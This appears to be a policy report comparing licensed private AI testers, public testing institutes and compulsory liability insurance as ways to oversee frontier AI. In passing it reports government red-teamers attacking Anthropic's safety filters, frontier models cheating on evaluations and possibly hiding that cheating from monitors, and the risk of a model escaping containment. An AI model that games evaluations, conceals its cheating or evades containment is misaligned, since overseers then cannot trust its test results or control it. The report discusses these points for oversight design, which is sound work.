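American IVO laws approve firms rather than individual auditors. Approving individuals has an advantage when there are few firms, because a regulator could remove one dishonest auditor and let the rest of the firm keep working. However, it would not stop managers from pressing their staff to be lenient. A regulator could approve both firms and individuals, as many countries do with financial auditors.

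Work to build an AI assurance profession has been slow. The group responsible for it launched only in June 2026, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK. In its first year, the group is to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills testers need, and list the information clients should give them. A certification scheme would come later, probably beginning with AI auditors.

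The roadmap also created an £11 million fund for new ways to test highly capable AI, which OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) lists as active. DSIT argued that the fund was needed because the market gives investors little incentive to pay for such work. This is some evidence against Hadfield and Clark's expectation that private investors will build the tools for overseeing AI. They could reply that Britain doesn't require developers to buy oversight, and that investors would be more interested if it did.

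### Who might enter the market?

The FRONTIER Act would make entry easier by letting an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment. A small biology group could work for a licensed firm without getting its own licence, but it would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, secrecy and conflicts of interest. The licensed firm would remain responsible for the whole assessment. But if every IVO hired the same biology group, the IVOs would all miss the same weaknesses, even though developers would appear to have a choice of testers.

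Nonprofits such as METR and SecureBio already have the skills to test frontier models. Donations make them less dependent on developers' fees, but donors can withdraw their support, and a nonprofit can't raise money by selling shares. Nonprofits may also prefer research to running much the same tests on each new model.

Start-ups can sell shares, but their investors usually want rapid growth. A testing firm can't grow for long by adding frontier developers as customers, because there are only six, so it would have to sell each one more services or find other customers. Selling developers extra services would create the same conflict of interest that repairs created for New York's garages, so selling to banks or governments would be safer.

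Security companies already have such customers. They know how to break into networks and keep secrets, so they are well suited to cyber testing. They would need to hire biologists or subcontractors to test for weapons risk.

The large accounting firms are best placed to do compliance audits, which involve checking records and interviewing staff. The FRONTIER Act would require a compliance auditor to have experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could bring in outside specialists. Losing Larch would hardly affect a firm with thousands of other clients, but it could matter a great deal to the partners who handle its account, as Enron did to Arthur Andersen's partners in Houston. A large firm may also sell consulting to developers or, like Accenture, have a business partnership with one.

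Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, says that "a competitive market of independent verifiers" will work, but in 2025 Fathom told California legislators that probably only a handful of organisations were qualified. The Institute for Security and Technology finds that OpenAI's plan for federal law explains how to override state laws in much more detail than how to create the assessors, and that most of what the plan needs doesn't yet exist. Plenty of firms could probably check compliance soon after a law required it, but judging whether a model is too dangerous needs rarer skills, which a law can't create quickly.

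### Paying for capacity

Public money or donations could pay for training and equipment before testers have enough clients to cover the cost. The earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year until 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that develops tests for advanced AI. King wants Congress to support the centre so that it can give government and industry shared methods. New firms would then need to develop fewer methods of their own. Government could also pay private firms to recheck one another's work, which would give them a customer that wants them to find faults.

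A common fund would make testers less eager to please individual developers, and it could also pay a firm to stay available when it had no model to test. If six developers split the cost of keeping one spare firm like the $12 million one, each would pay $2 million a year. The FRONTIER Act already includes a fee for large developers, but only to cover the cost of registering them. Congress could increase the fee to pay for testing capacity.

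Testers could share their most expensive facilities, such as secure rooms, computing and practice networks. If four firms each spent $2 million a year on these, one shared centre costing $3 million would save them $5 million. It would also let a new firm start work without building its own. But a fault in a shared practice network could distort every firm's results, and a break-in could expose every developer's secrets.

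Mutual recognition between countries would make better use of scarce testers. Hadfield and Clark describe arrangements in which one country accepts tests that a private regulator carried out in another, against a common standard. If the United States, Britain and Japan all accepted one biology test of Larch's model, two teams would be free to test something else. But Larch would pay for one test instead of three, so testers would earn less unless they charged more for the test that counted everywhere. Mutual recognition therefore helps most when testers have more work than they can do, and could drive some of them out of business when they don't.

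Automated testing could reduce the need for staff and help small firms compete, but the most capable models belong to the companies that the firms test. A tester that uses Larch's model to assess Larch depends on its client for a tool as well as a fee. When the model reviews transcripts, it might also miss the kinds of mistakes that it makes itself. If the tester uses a competitor's model instead, Larch may not trust that model with its records, and the competitor has an interest in the result. A model with public weights can run on the tester's own computers, so Larch's records don't have to go to a competitor, but it may be less capable than the model under test.

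A tester can measure how much its AI reader misses by planting faults. Suppose it mixes 100 invented cases of cheating with the real transcripts, and the reader finds 80 of them. If the reader also finds 40 real cases, the true number is probably about 50:

40 ÷ 0.8 = 50

The estimate is right only if the real cheating is about as easy to spot as the invented cases. If Larch's model hides its cheating better than the tester can imitate, the reader will miss more cases than estimated.

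## Would public testing or compulsory insurance work better?

Since so few private firms can test frontier models, government could do the testing itself. It could also make developers buy liability insurance and leave insurers to find out how dangerous the models are. Britain and the United States already have public testers, and the European Union gained the power to evaluate models in August 2026. Compulsory insurance for frontier developers is still a proposal.

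### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), known until 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, is a research body inside the British government's science and technology department. It tests leading models before and after release and reports to policymakers on the risks. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, a budget of £66 million a year, and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. Its leaders have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

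In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, nearly twice its yearly budget, as AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. The same Budget set aside £40 million for a separate unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

Hadfield and Clark doubted that public employees would have the incentives and support to invent good tools for overseeing AI. AISI is some evidence against this. It has hired senior people from the companies whose models it tests, and it publishes testing software for outside researchers to use.

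AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it depends on agreements with developers. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the access Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart. Anthropic gave the government testers early versions of its filters for dangerous requests before deploying them. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against better protected ones. They also saw internal documents and the filters' scores for each attempt. One of their attacks worked so widely that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

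Few private testers have had access this good. But Anthropic wrote the account and chose which findings to describe, and nothing requires it to keep granting such access.

### The American centre

The American centre, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

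In May 2026 the centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow testing before release and in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

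It does this with very little money. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a higher figure, about $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a two-year loan. The previous section's hypothetical testing firm, with 20 researchers, would need $12 million a year.

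The centre has also had political trouble. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer reports that this was partly because the administration disliked Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. By November the centre had no permanent head, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some hope this will bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that officials will alter or suppress its findings to suit the industry.

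The centre still publishes some work. In November it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring how much a model helps its user. It has also worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI released in October.

DualChem is a test of 600 questions about chemistry that could serve either good or harmful purposes. Experts chose the questions, and doctoral-level reviewers checked them. Scale AI ran the test on about 30 frontier models. The models were generally about 50 per cent accurate, and the best reached about 67 per cent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually answered a question even when they identified a possible harmful use for it.

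The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such pattern. This suggests that the models are bad at weighing risks against benefits. The result doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon with their help, because answering a question correctly is much easier than doing the laboratory work. To measure whether a model helps novices do that work, a tester would have to compare people who have the model with similar people who don't.

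The centre's results also have little influence in government. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reports that the centre appears to have tested the model involved a few days before it went offline, but that the results had little influence. Treasury and White House officials had more influence. No one in government or at the developers is legally required to act on the centre's findings.

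### Europe's legal powers

The European Commission has the powers that the British and American testers lack. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself when a developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether it is complying, or when the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. If Larch, the hypothetical developer, refused, the Commission could fine it. If the Commission found a serious risk, it could require Larch to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

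A panel of 60 independent experts, in place since 1 June 2026, helps the Commission decide what to investigate. The Next Web reports that at least 80 per cent of the experts must come from the EU or closely associated European countries, and no more than three from any one country. If the panel believes that a model poses a specific risk across the EU, it can issue a "qualified alert", which allows the Commission to investigate. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer.

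This gives Europe a formal process, which the United States lacks, by which a scientist's concern can lead to an order against a model. But the Commission has had these powers for only a few months. It still needs people who can run the tests, and the experts it appoints may come from the same small group of private testers that developers use.

### What public testers can and can't do better

A public tester such as AISI loses no income if it finds a flaw in Larch's model, whereas a private firm hired by Larch may lose its next contract. AISI may still soften its criticism, since Larch can withhold its next model. A legal right to access would remove that pressure, but it would also help private testers, so it is as much an argument for compulsory access as for public testing.

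Public testers can also use classified information. A biologist at a private firm may not know which steps have stopped real weapons programmes, and officials may not want to tell her. But the government can't publish a finding that would reveal those secrets, so the public has to trust officials, just as readers of METR's redacted reports have to trust METR.

Governments have their own interests in the results. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad among CAISSI's duties. A centre with that duty may be reluctant to announce that an American model is dangerous. AISI faces a milder version of this problem, because the British government wants AI companies to invest in Britain. A government could also be too hard on a company it dislikes.

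Legislation can partly protect a public tester. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would write the American centre's role into law and allow it up to $20 million a year. An administration could then no longer abolish the centre quietly, though it could still ignore it. A fixed term for the director and a duty to publish results would address the problems of 2026 more directly.

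A public tester would also have difficulty with pay and procurement. A government can't offer researchers shares in a fast-growing company, and it may take months to approve a large purchase. If buying computing for a test takes four months, Larch will have released two more models before the test starts. AISI partly avoids this delay because it has priority on public computers. Cheaper tests aren't a good solution, because AISI has warned that a small computing budget can make a model's cyber abilities look weaker than they are. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

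### The argument for compulsory insurance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues for insurance in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by AI Frontiers in July 2026. He shares the worry that testers paid by developers will be lenient. He adds that private testers are meant to make up for an agency's lack of expertise, but that the agency would need much of that expertise to catch lenient testers.

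Weil would make developers carry insurance against the harm they cause other people. An insurer that underestimates the danger loses money on claims, and one that overestimates it charges too much and loses the client, so insurers profit from being accurate. To assess the danger, an insurer could employ specialists or hire an independent testing firm, which would then answer to a company that wants accurate results.

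In the earlier hospital case, Larch's managers ignored an engineer's warning about the safeguards, and an injured patient sued for $5 million. Under Weil's plan, Larch's insurer would have to pay if the patient won, so it would want to hear about that warning before the release. It could refuse to cover the model until Larch fixed the flaw. If the law barred developers from operating without insurance, that refusal would stop the release, whereas a bad report from an IVO under the FRONTIER Act would not.

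Insurance could also make Larch careless, because its insurer would pay for its mistakes. Weil would therefore make the developer pay part of each loss. For example, Larch might pay the first $1 million of the patient's claim and a higher premium the next year.

Car insurance is one of Weil's models. American insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, among other things. A driver might not pay much extra to protect strangers, but insurers have to pay when the driver injures one. He thinks this model fits AI better than the modern version of Underwriters Laboratories does, because people who buy electrical goods are usually the ones at risk from them, whereas many victims of AI will be strangers to both the developer and its customers.

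Weil says government would need no AI expertise to run the scheme, because it would only set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. But he wants the minimum to vary with the circumstances, so somebody would have to decide which circumstances are more dangerous. If the law required $500 million of cover for one model and $5 billion for another, officials would need a reason for the difference.

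### Losses too large to insure

An insurer cares about a loss only up to the amount it would have to pay. Suppose Larch carries $1 billion of cover and its models create a risk of ordinary break-ins and a risk of a catastrophe.

| Harm | Chance each year | Total loss | Expected yearly loss to society | Expected yearly cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins | 1 in 10 | $100 million | $10 million | $10 million |
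| Catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $1 million |

A $2 million testing programme that halved the risk of break-ins would save the insurer $5 million, so it would be worth buying. A programme at the same price that halved the risk of catastrophe would save society $500 million a year but the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer would not buy it.

Raising the minimum cover would help only as far as insurers could pay. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and accepts that no private pool of capital could cover a loss that large. For losses above the limit, he says, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He would also keep public oversight of the most extreme risks, although that oversight requires the expertise that insurance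 was supposed to make unnecessary.

Weil also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. This would make more money available to back each promise to pay, and give Larch a reason to care how its competitors behave. But Larch could do little about a careless competitor unless it could see how that company works internally.

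The government could instead pay part of the largest losses, as it would after a terrorist attack under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Victims would be more likely to receive compensation, but insurers would have no additional reason to prevent the losses that taxpayers covered.

Another proposal is that when a developer narrowly avoids a disaster, a court could award punitive damages that reflect how bad the disaster might have been. Courts wouldn't have to wait for a catastrophe, but they would have to estimate the chance of something that hadn't happened. Some states, including California, don't let insurers cover punitive damages, so developers there would have to pay them themselves.

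His best reply is that precautions against ordinary losses also prevent worse ones. Stronger containment would have helped prevent the attack on Hugging Face, and it might one day stop a more dangerous model from escaping. The reply works well for cyberattacks and loss of control but less well for biological weapons, because an insurer worried about break-ins and fraud has little reason to hire a biologist.

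### Prices without loss records

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and frontier AI has few. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before they had any record of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors that had never melted down. Insurers need only a price at which they are willing to offer cover, and they can charge more when the risk is unclear. A developer could then lower its premium by making its models easier to examine.

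The nuclear example also shows the limits of insurance, because private insurers could price a small part of the risk but not a large accident. In 1957 they would cover only about $60 million per reactor, so the government promised up to $500 million more and capped total liability.

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* estimates that it took about 20 years to mature, and argues that insurers never developed the means to verify their clients' security. They learned to price the risk without doing much to reduce it. The paper is about businesses that use AI, whose insurers often can't tell which models a client runs or whether its safeguards exist. Frontier developers should be easier to examine, because there are few of them and each would justify a costly inspection.

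But an insurer that wants an accurate test can't always get one. METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it scored cheating. An insurer would have had the same results, and having money at stake would not have helped it decide which estimate to believe. Insurers may respond by charging every developer a high premium, in which case a developer would save little by being careful.

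### Harms that no court can trace

Liability insurance pays only when the insured company is legally responsible. If the victims of an epidemic never learn that Larch's model helped start it, nobody will sue Larch, and its insurer will pay nothing.

The same problem affects smaller harms. Suppose Larch's model contributes to $100 million of fraud each year, but victims can prove its role in only a fifth of the cases. The insurer expects to pay $20 million and would not spend more than that on prevention, even if $30 million would stop all the fraud. Strict liability, under which victims need not prove carelessness, would help some of them, but they would still have to prove the model's role.

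An insurer wants to know about every flaw before a release, but it may not want a written record that a court could later read. It pays for Larch's defence, so it gains when a victim can't prove what happened. Weil's disclosure rules would help if they covered the insurer's test results as well as its final estimate of the risk.

### What insurers sell in 2026

Insurers already cover some harms from AI. AI Frontiers reports that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for losses caused by chatbot errors, and some cyber insurers now cover deepfake fraud and security failures caused by AI. Some AI companies have bought insurance for the actions of their AI agents.

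Other insurers are withdrawing cover for AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. A hospital whose policy includes such a clause could have no cover if a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice.

None of these products does what Weil wants. They mostly cover errors, breaches and fraud on a scale an insurer can afford, and mostly protect businesses that use AI. He doesn't expect insurers to offer catastrophe cover on their own, because a developer that would go bankrupt after a catastrophe has little reason to buy it. A legal requirement would create demand, but insurers could still refuse to sell. If none would cover Larch, legislators would have to let it operate without full insurance or stop it from operating.

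### Combining the three

| | Licensed firms that developers pay | Public testers | Insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Can pay well, but few firms have the skills | Strong in Britain; thinly funded in the United States | Would have to hire the same scarce specialists |
| Independence | Want to keep the client | No client, but politicians can interfere | Strong for losses they would pay, weak for catastrophes |
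| Speed | Can expand quickly if there is demand | Depends on budgets and purchasing rules | Yearly policies, with a new review after a major change |
| Secret information | Depends on the contract or the law | Can use classified knowledge; can compel access only in the EU | Can refuse to insure a developer that withholds information |
| Who pays | Developers, through fees | Mostly taxpayers | Developers, through premiums |
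| Accountability | Can lose their licences | Answer to elected politicians, who may also suppress results | Lose money, up to the limit of the policy |

These weaknesses differ enough that a mixture could do better than any one of the three approaches. Government could write the tests and private firms could run them. Firms would then compete on cost but couldn't choose an easier test, and an agency could compare their results. DualChem shows that a private firm can help write the test too. However, Meta owns nearly half of Scale AI, so government would need to control who sees the questions. A fixed test would also go out of date quickly, and a firm paid only to run it would have little reason to look for dangers the test missed.

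Alternatively, government could test for national-security risks and private firms could do the rest. This would put classified knowledge where it is most useful. The secure enclave that Google tried in 2026 could help, because it hides a tester's questions from the model's developer. Google DeepMind researchers expect hiding the questions to matter most for cyber tests and tests by governments, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

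But most of the dangers that frontier testing covers, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, are matters of national security. Six developers would need about 36 tests a year for each danger, which is close to the total number of evaluations the American centre had completed by May 2026. Without far more money, the public tester would have to choose which models to test or get help from firms with security clearance.

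Insurers could also hire the testers, as Weil suggests. He notes that Congress could require this by amending the FRONTIER Act, which already provides for licensed testers. According to a commentary in Fortune, independent testing would come before insurance and give insurers the information they need to enter the market. Testing and insurance could develop together if the law required a small amount of cover at first and raised the amount as insurers learned more.

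An insurer that covers Larch for only one year may not want to spend $2 million on a test, because Larch could take the results to a cheaper insurer the next year. Insurers could avoid this by sharing the cost of a laboratory, as car insurers do. The laboratory would still concentrate on the harms its funders expected to pay for, so a public tester with a legal right to examine the model would have to look for other harms.
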